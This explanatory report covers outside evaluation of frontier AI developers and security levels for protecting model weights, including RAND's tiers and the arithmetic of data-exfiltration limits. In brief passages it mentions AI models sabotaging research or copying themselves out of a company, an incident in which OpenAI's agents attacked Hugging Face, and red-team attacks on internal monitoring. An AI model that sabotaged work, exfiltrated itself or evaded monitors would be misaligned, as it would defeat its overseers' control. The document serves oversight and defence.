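In outside testing, an evaluator runs its own tests on the model, usually shortly before release. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September. The evaluator does not have to trust the company's scores, but it sees little of how the company trained the model or uses it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one remedy, used in its work on GPT-5. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading, although METR was still relying on OpenAI's word.

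In the second method, outsiders review the company's report and the evidence behind it. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic:

| Date of review | What METR reviewed | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage risk | Agreed with the assessment; redactions justified on balance |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence generally clear; more analysis needed in places |
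| 8 May 2026 | February Risk Report, automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low; evidence in the report inadequate |
| 5 November 2026 | August Risk Report, automated research | Agreed that the risk was low; early warning threshold plausibly already crossed |

The March entry comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August chapter on misalignment.

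The May review is the most instructive. Anthropic had argued, based partly on its staff survey, that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was small, its questions poorly framed and its answer options too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Besides the miscounted response, METR found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. METR published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating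 Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company changed.

By November the same gap had become the central issue. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said its models had not reached that line. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could have been above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the line, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The disagreement matters because Anthropic planned to be monitoring its whole development process and to have stronger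 protection against theft by the time it reached the line.

Both reviews of the chapters on automated research support the company's overall rating but criticise how the company reached it, and the criticism is more useful to readers than the agreement.

Version 3.0 requires external review only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet meet them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, may ask for a review, but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, check the draft of that report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this took 24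 minutes. An automated check like this may catch errors quickly, but it is not independent, and the model disclosed the conflict of interest at the start of its review.

The third method is to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions as staff make them and talk to employees. This lets them check whether the company keeps its promises between reports, which is hard for someone who only tests models or reads documents.

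### The September 2026 pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that included independent evaluation but no instructions for carrying it out.

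The negotiations went less smoothly than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*) that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish and feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts.

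On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR that were much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company fixed the redaction categories in advance, and that METR staff on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

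These terms apply only to the top tier of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that outsiders reviewed a report unless the company also discloses the terms of the review.

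The terms of METR's two reviews of the August report illustrate this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the review of automated research, METR had far more data and about 15 staff interviews, but that review did have redactions. Both reviews were agreed before the October announcement, so neither shows how the new terms work.

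Funding is the other weak point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company, and Clubic's account of the same post adds that they should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

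Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. This difference affected two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for broad access, protection from retaliation and control over findings.

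### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website. According to the National Law Review, a large developer must do so before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must summarise the model's abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. Under the statute, a model is deployed once its developer makes it available for others to use, unless their main purpose is to develop or test it. A public preview like the one Google offered in March 2025 would therefore probably count as deployment.

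Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. This is the nearest thing in American law to reporting before release, but only officials see the summaries, and the company writes them. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. His complaint is in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

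SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, although what counts as a trade secret is open to dispute. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for it permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

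The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can take up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. It publishes a public summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

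Californians are thus more likely to see a report, while European officials are more likely to see a complete one.

### How the companies compare

The table gives each company's latest recorded position and its date. The entries on frameworks are based on METR's list as it stood in December 2025. The spring 2026 assessment of Google and Meta is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from four companies' internal use of AI. "None listed" means that METR's list of updates included no assessment of that company as of 5 November 2026, though other evaluators may have done one.

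| Developer | Publication of results | Outside checks | EU Code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card at each release; Risk Report every 3–6 months (policy 3.0, February 2026) | Tests, report reviews and, since October 2026, embedded METR staff | Signed |
| OpenAI | Safety report with each major launch (2026) | METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026); METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring (October 2026) | Signed |
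| Google DeepMind | Model card and safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | METR assessment (February–March 2026) | Signed |
| Meta | Safety framework (December 2025) | METR assessment (February–March 2026) | Declined |
| xAI | Model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (2026) | None listed | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Amazon | Safety framework; report on Nova Premier under it (July 2025) | None listed | Signed |
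| Microsoft | Safety framework (December 2025) | None listed | Signed |
| Mistral | No safety framework (December 2025) | None listed | Signed |
| Zhipu AI, Minimax | No safety framework, though both signed the Seoul commitments (December 2025) | None listed | Not signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not among the Seoul signatories (December 2025) | None listed | Not signed |

Anthropic's record is the fullest and has drawn the most published criticism. The two are connected, which raises a problem for the idea of publishing.

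### Whether publication rewards looking less hard

A company that tests its models thoroughly will find more dangerous abilities than one that tests them lightly. If both publish, the careful company looks worse. Suppose that two companies have equally dangerous models, each of which succeeds at some harmful task 5% of the time. One company makes 100 independent attempts and the other makes 10. The chance that each can truthfully report no successes is:

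100 attempts: 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

10 attempts: 0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The lazier company is about a hundred times more likely to publish a clean result. It does this without lying, and it also saves money.

Required tests would remove this advantage if they specified the number of attempts and the effort put into elicitation, but current law mostly doesn't specify these. Under the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, two companies can both comply with SB 53 after very different amounts of testing. The EU goes further by requiring outside evaluators, though the exceptions to this requirement will matter a good deal in practice.

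Outside review also helps because a reviewer can refuse to treat thin evidence as reassuring. In May 2026, for example, METR rejected a small survey as support for a "very low" rating. A reviewer could likewise have pointed out that the ten clean attempts in the example above prove little.

As long as review is voluntary, companies that invite reviewers look worse than companies that don't. Rodriguez said that METR's November report may be the scariest AI report she had ever read. It covered only Anthropic, which had opened its records, and nobody outside the other companies knows whether their research has sped up as much as Anthropic's. Assessing several developers at once reduces this penalty. METR did so in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late in the year. But all four companies had agreed to take part, and only a legal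 duty would bring in a developer that prefers not to be examined.

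## Choosing a security level for model weights

When an evaluation shows that a model could be dangerous, the developer usually relies on safeguards that work only while it controls the model. It therefore has to decide how capable an attacker it should be able to stop from stealing the weights. Safety frameworks express that decision as a security level.

### What a thief gains

A thief who runs a copy of a model on other computers escapes the developer's account checks, filters and monitoring. The copy keeps the model's trained refusals, because they are part of the weights, but the thief can try any number of prompts to get around them or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

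Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture (the design of its network), but might be able to infer it from the weights. A thief without the computers to run the model could still sell the copy or put it online.

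By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

### Weights, training methods and internal systems

Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because they are very large files and most staff can work with a model without reading them directly. Training methods are much harder to contain, because they may exist in code, in documents and in the memory of everyone who has worked on them, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's work to these methods and identified 44 ways to steal them. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including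 employees who unintentionally reveal something in conversation.

A thief can use a stolen model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has enough computing power, data and engineers. A company may therefore choose different security levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. But the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so protecting the weights poorly also puts those methods at risk.

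The internal systems that need protection include the code that reads the weights, the software that checks staff identities and the records of who has had access. An attacker who takes over an authorised employee's account may not need to break any encryption. Internal AI tools with broad access, such as coding assistants, can also show staff information they have no permission to see.

### The five levels

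RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each. The table combines RAND's controls with its estimates of the resources of each class of attacker, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

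| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access limits and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
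| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but existing access | A few central copies, software that prevents copying, approval by two people for sensitive code, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, guards, a ban on personal devices nearby, four independent layers |
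| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The budgets leave out what an attacker already has. A state may have spent years collecting software flaws that nobody else knows about, and it can reuse them at little extra cost, so a $10 million operation by such a state is far more dangerous than one by a group starting from nothing. RAND estimates that leading states can run operations of the SL4 kind more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

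SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. An insider may have no criminal intent, since a foreign agency can pose as a campaign for more openness or slower AI development, depending on what the employee believes. SL3 therefore limits what even trusted staff can do. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a system that restricts the output.

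SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware that runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but RAND considered the technology immature in mid-2024.

RAND intended the levels as rough benchmarks, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For higher levels, their views ranged from thinking SL3 was enough to stop every attacker to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND's wording also becomes more cautious, saying that a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most of the attacks in its class, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Installing every control on the list gives a company good reason for confidence, but doesn't prove that an attacker will fail.

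### Work on the highest level

In 2024, RAND said SL5 was not yet achievable. It did not think off-the-shelf products could protect a company's internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Companies would probably need help from the national security community, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since begun writing a detailed specification for the level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present a first version in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The online edition (2026), updated on 4 June, contains 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings,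 hardware and staff, because companies must plan these years ahead.

The standard's *security architecture* restricts the protected areas that hold the weights to a single facility and physically limits how fast data can leave them. Links between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the data. The standard's *threat model* also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a kind of insider threat.

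The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That goal implies they cannot do so now. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, places frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to well-resourced states. This is an outsider's estimate, and a company's actual defences could be better or worse.

### From a capability threshold to a security level

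A safety framework sets a minimum level of security for each capability threshold. Choosing that level starts with what the model could do without its safeguards, because a thief could obtain the model without them. An early version of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, tied security to a model's risk score before safeguards.

The company then has to ask who might steal the model, since the thief may not be the person who misuses it. A novice who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon probably could not break into a frontier developer, but a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an angry employee could publish them. The security level should therefore match the most capable attacker likely to try. For a model that could help novices make such weapons, this suggests at least SL3. A model that could substantially advance a state's weapons programme gives states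 a direct reason to steal it, which suggests SL4 or SL5.

The security has to be in place before the model crosses the threshold, because improving it later cannot recover a stolen copy. Developers regularly save unfinished versions of the weights during training, so by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, a version with that ability may have been on the company's servers for weeks. An intruder may have had access to those servers for even longer, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before being discovered.

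A company gets little warning from evaluations unless it tests during training, sets an early warning line below the real threshold, and forecasts what its next model will be able to do. Even six months' notice may be too little if the company trains several new models while it upgrades its security. If the upgrade is late, the safe course is to postpone the training run or stop it before the model reaches the threshold.

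### An example

Suppose a company at SL2 promises to reach SL3 before any of its models can significantly help novices trying to make a known biological weapon. Halfway through a training run, it tests a saved version of the model with the safeguards off. Novices using the model complete 45% of a planning exercise correctly, compared with 25% for novices using only the internet. The company had decided in advance that only a gap of 10 percentage points or less would rule out this ability.

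The gap is 20 points, so the company must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. It considers criminals and insiders the most likely thieves, which confirms SL3 as the minimum. If it also expected a standard operation by a state agency, perhaps because the model was commercially valuable, it would need SL4. It pauses training and makes these changes:

- It finds every copy of the weights, deletes those it does not need and moves the rest to three central locations.
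- It gives researchers software that lets them use and train the model without reading the weights.
- It allows 20 people to make copies, each of which needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.
- It gives an outside team of expert hackers an employee's login and pays them to try to steal the weights.
- It limits the data that can leave the storage system and sets up alarms for unusual traffic.

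These are only some of SL3's controls, and the company needs all of them before it can claim the level. The upgrade is also late, because the version the company tested is already dangerous and has been on a system that was not designed to stop criminal groups or insiders. If the company had started the upgrade when an earlier model came close to the threshold, it would not have had to interrupt the run.

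### Limiting outgoing data

Weights are large, so a slow connection makes them slow to steal. Suppose that the company's weights take up one terabyte and that its storage system can send out no more than one megabyte a second:

1 terabyte ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000,000 seconds

1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 11.6 days

Without the limit, a thief could copy the same file in about 17 minutes over a connection that carried one gigabyte a second. Staff could easily miss a theft that short, but they have a reasonable chance of noticing one that lasts 11 days.

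A thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well. In some models, a quarter of the weights might also be enough to provide dangerous abilities, because many models have partly separate sections. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of the whole. The last column below uses RAND's example for SL4, which lets data equal to 5% of the weights' size leave each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

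| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, cut from 16 bits to 4 | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| RAND's cautious assumption of a tenth | 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | 2 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 gigabytes | 17 hours | 15 months |

A limit of one megabyte a second may therefore give defenders less than a day. It is also more than 600 times looser than RAND's example for SL4. RAND would be stricter still, because it advises calculating the limit from the smaller, useful size.

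A strict limit can interfere with the company's business. At about six characters a word, 1.6 kilobytes a second is roughly 260 words a second, too few for a chatbot with millions of users. The company could run more copies of the model, each with its own limited connection, but it would then have to guard more copies. RAND says the right figure for SL4 needs more research.

At SL3, RAND suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for researchers who run their own code on the weights, which is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. It also suggests monthly allowances of one gigabyte each for up to 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove a 250-gigabyte copy of the weights in five months, so a company that uses personal allowances should also limit the total across accounts.

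The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the connection and can cut it. A patient thief can also send data slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic. Stealing the full terabyte at a tenth of the one-megabyte-per-second limit takes 116 days but is much less likely to set off an alarm.

### What a data limit does not stop

Someone can carry the weights out on a disk, or copy them from a place the limit does not cover. *Security*, a talk from May 2025, reported that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. An insider who is allowed to make copies, or who can change the software that sets the limit, can also bypass it. SL4 therefore puts the limit in hardware. Even the SL5 standard allows larger transfers between protected areas on encrypted disks, so a company needs separate controls on who handles the disks and the keys.

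Other attackers use the model without copying its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access. A data limit would not have stopped them, because they only needed the model's answers.

An attacker can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and the resulting model may lack some of the original's abilities. Developers can look for suspicious patterns of questions and limit how many each customer asks, but an attacker may spread the questions over many accounts.

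Limiting how much data can leave a developer's systems each hour does almost nothing to protect training methods. Even at RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief could send out more than 60,000 words of notes in an hour. If small models become dangerous, these limits will also protect their weights less well, because smaller files take less time to send out.

### Slower research and determined states

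High security slows research. RAND acknowledges that much popular software for debugging models and studying how they work does not meet SL3, because it needs full access to the weights. Security reviews can also delay work, some of which may be safety research. The experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it.

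Companies can reduce the burden of security by building secure software for common tasks, keeping an isolated room for work that needs full access, and reserving the strictest controls for their most dangerous models. The top security levels remain burdensome, however. To protect training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even living quarters on site. They found that experts generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security was expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the expense for a particular company. This is a good argument for tying security to evaluation results, because a company can then adopt the most burdensome controls only when it has evidence that a theft would do great harm.

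A second objection is that no company can stop a determined state on its own. RAND's assessment of SL5 largely supports this, but the lower levels are still useful. A company at SL4 could stop most of the operations that leading states run routinely. Those states would then have to make the theft one of their few top priorities, and many models would not be worth that. Delaying a theft also helps, because a stolen model is worth less once better ones are available.

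Companies need government help to defend against the remaining attacks. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Governments can offer intelligence about attackers and help vet staff, but companies would have to start working with them years before they need the protection. Such help does not protect a company from its own government. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

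### Models with openly released weights

RAND's levels do not apply to models whose weights are already public, because guarding the developer's copy cannot keep those weights secret. Releasing weights openly can be a reasonable choice, since it lets outside researchers study the model and businesses run it on their own computers.

Security levels still matter before a company releases a model's weights openly. An open release is as irreversible as a theft, and it gives the weights to everyone, including attackers who could not have stolen them. The company should therefore protect the weights until it has tested the model without safeguards and decided that the risks of release are acceptable. It should also test the model after further training, because people who download the model can retrain it.

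A framework contradicts itself if it requires SL3 for a dangerous model but lets the company publish that model's weights, because publishing them gives criminals the ability that SL3 is meant to stop them from stealing. The framework should rule out an open release for any model that crosses the threshold, or explain what has changed to make the ability less dangerous.

Open models also affect how much security closed models need. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, stealing a closed one adds little to that danger. The closed model's developer may then have good reason to lower the security level it requires for that ability, but it should first check that the open model is as capable. The closed model may also have other abilities that still justify the higher level.

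## How security commitments differ and how to check them

A security commitment is easiest to judge when the company says which kinds of attacker it intends to stop, but few companies do. When a company does, outsiders can ask whether those are the right attackers to protect the model against, and they can recognise a failure if a theft becomes public.

### What the companies promise

The policies in this table, except Anthropic's, are the versions in force in late 2025. The dates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Several companies have revised their policies since, so anyone judging a company today will need to check for a newer version.

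| Developer and policy | Attacker or level named | Trigger | Insiders and states | Controls and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "Most attackers", under its ASL-3 protections | Significant help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | Leaves out insiders with access to the weights and states that target the company | Ten controls listed in August 2026; roughly yearly outside review of procedures |
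| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | None; "appropriate" controls | "High" capability; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Sets no attacker as the limit | Access management, layered defences, third-party security audits |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | RAND's SL2 to SL4 | SL2 for weapons and hacking; up to SL4 for automated AI research | Depends on the level: SL2 leaves out insiders, SL4 covers most state operations | RAND's benchmarks for each level |
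| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | None; protection against hacking and theft | "High" or "Critical" risk | Limits staff access; does not single out states | Access for a core research team, or for a few experts at "Critical" |
| xAI (August 2025) | A motivated non-state actor | None; applies at all times | Leaves out states | "Appropriate" security standards |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | "High" risk | Covers insiders; stronger protection at "Critical" still to be developed | Restricted access, expert attack tests |
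| Amazon (February 2025) | None; "appropriate" safeguards | A critical capability threshold | Sets no attacker as the limit | Encryption, isolated hardware, monitoring |
| Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | No published framework (late 2025) | – | – | – |

xAI's goal is modest, but an outsider could show that the company had missed it: if a criminal group stole the weights, xAI would have failed. OpenAI lists more controls without specifying which thieves they should stop, so the same theft would not clearly break its promise.

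Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with outside advice because it uses RAND's levels. The company recommends only SL2 at its first biological threshold, reasoning that people with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal a model. This overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could pass them the weights. Google DeepMind also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, which leaves some doubt about when it will meet them itself.

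Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but a company that meets ASL-3 has not claimed to meet SL3. SL3 security should stop an insider who already has access to the weights, a threat that ASL-3 does not cover.

### Reading the wording

OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires "appropriate security controls" for models with High capability, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" above its thresholds. Each company decides what is appropriate, so almost nothing it does could break the promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks and found that most companies qualify significant actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

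Suppose instead that a company wrote:

"From 1 March 2027, no employee acting alone will be able to copy the weights of a model above our biological threshold. Two people must approve each copy, and an outside firm will test this control every year."

This commitment specifies an attacker (a lone employee), a control, a date, the models it covers and the evidence the company will collect. If an employee working alone copied the weights on 2 March, that would show the company had not met it.

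Some phrases need a second look even when they sound precise:

- "Most attackers" is informative only if the company lists the rest. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did so. Anthropic covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods. It left out states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources.
- "In line with SL4" does not promise every control on RAND's list.
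- A number may measure effort, not protection. In the same version, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. Outsiders could check that figure, but a large team can still leave a door open.

Companies have a reasonable argument for not committing to specific security controls, because attackers adapt and a control that works this year may be obsolete the next. Anthropic stopped listing required controls for its future models because it found such lists too rigid. But the argument doesn't apply to which attackers a company will defend against or by when. A company can commit to both in its policy and describe its current controls in a dated report.

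### How Anthropic changed its promise about insiders

Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its safety policy, dated 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it by amending a footnote.

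The footnote defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised to stop "basic" insiders, who had no such access and couldn't request it. The definition of "sophisticated" was broader than the word suggests. It could cover every researcher able to ask for access and, read literally, might even include staff at the cloud companies that run the machines.

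Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections around Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The timing makes it look as though Anthropic narrowed the standard to one it could meet, but the reasons the company gave were about risk. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also thought that the employees able to steal the weights were too few to affect the risk much. For automated AI research, it was concerned about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

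The point about sabotage is sound, but the biological argument is weak, because a company that can fix a jailbreak still cannot recall weights that an employee has put online.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
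|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing scarce experts in making new kinds of these weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research; central records that AI searches for worrying behaviour by staff or models | Security roughly at SL4; even malicious insiders with the highest access cannot cause catastrophe |

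Anthropic now recommends much broader protection against insiders, including the chief executive, but says it cannot commit to the recommendations in the right-hand column on its own. Quoting that column as the company's promise therefore overstates its commitment. Anthropic would delay development to meet such a standard if it had a clear lead in highly capable models, or to match its rivals if they all had strong safety measures.

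In August 2026 Anthropic still excluded two groups from the attackers it protects against: sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, adds that Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop them.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dates for public goals, which the company does not treat as hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Only someone with the full list can check whether it meets that goal. The date is also late by the company's own forecast that its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027.

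Another goal was to build a mock research environment with extreme security. Anthropic moved the first deadline for this goal from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on general hardening. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, but had concentrated on how much isolation would reduce productivity rather than on matching physical security.

Outsiders can make these criticisms because Anthropic keeps a log that explains changes to its policy. Stelling and colleagues warn that without such a log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. Even with one, comparing the footnotes and definitions of successive versions is worthwhile.

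### What certificates, tests and audits prove

A certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, means an auditor found that a company has a working system for identifying and managing security risks. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, either on one date (Type 1) or over a period of months (Type 2). These documents are useful evidence of basic discipline, but they don't show that a company could stop an attack by a criminal syndicate or a state.

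A certificate's scope matters as much as its name, because a company might certify its customer service but not the computers on which it trains models. A claim that the company "aligns with" a standard is weaker still, because it can be made without any outside check.

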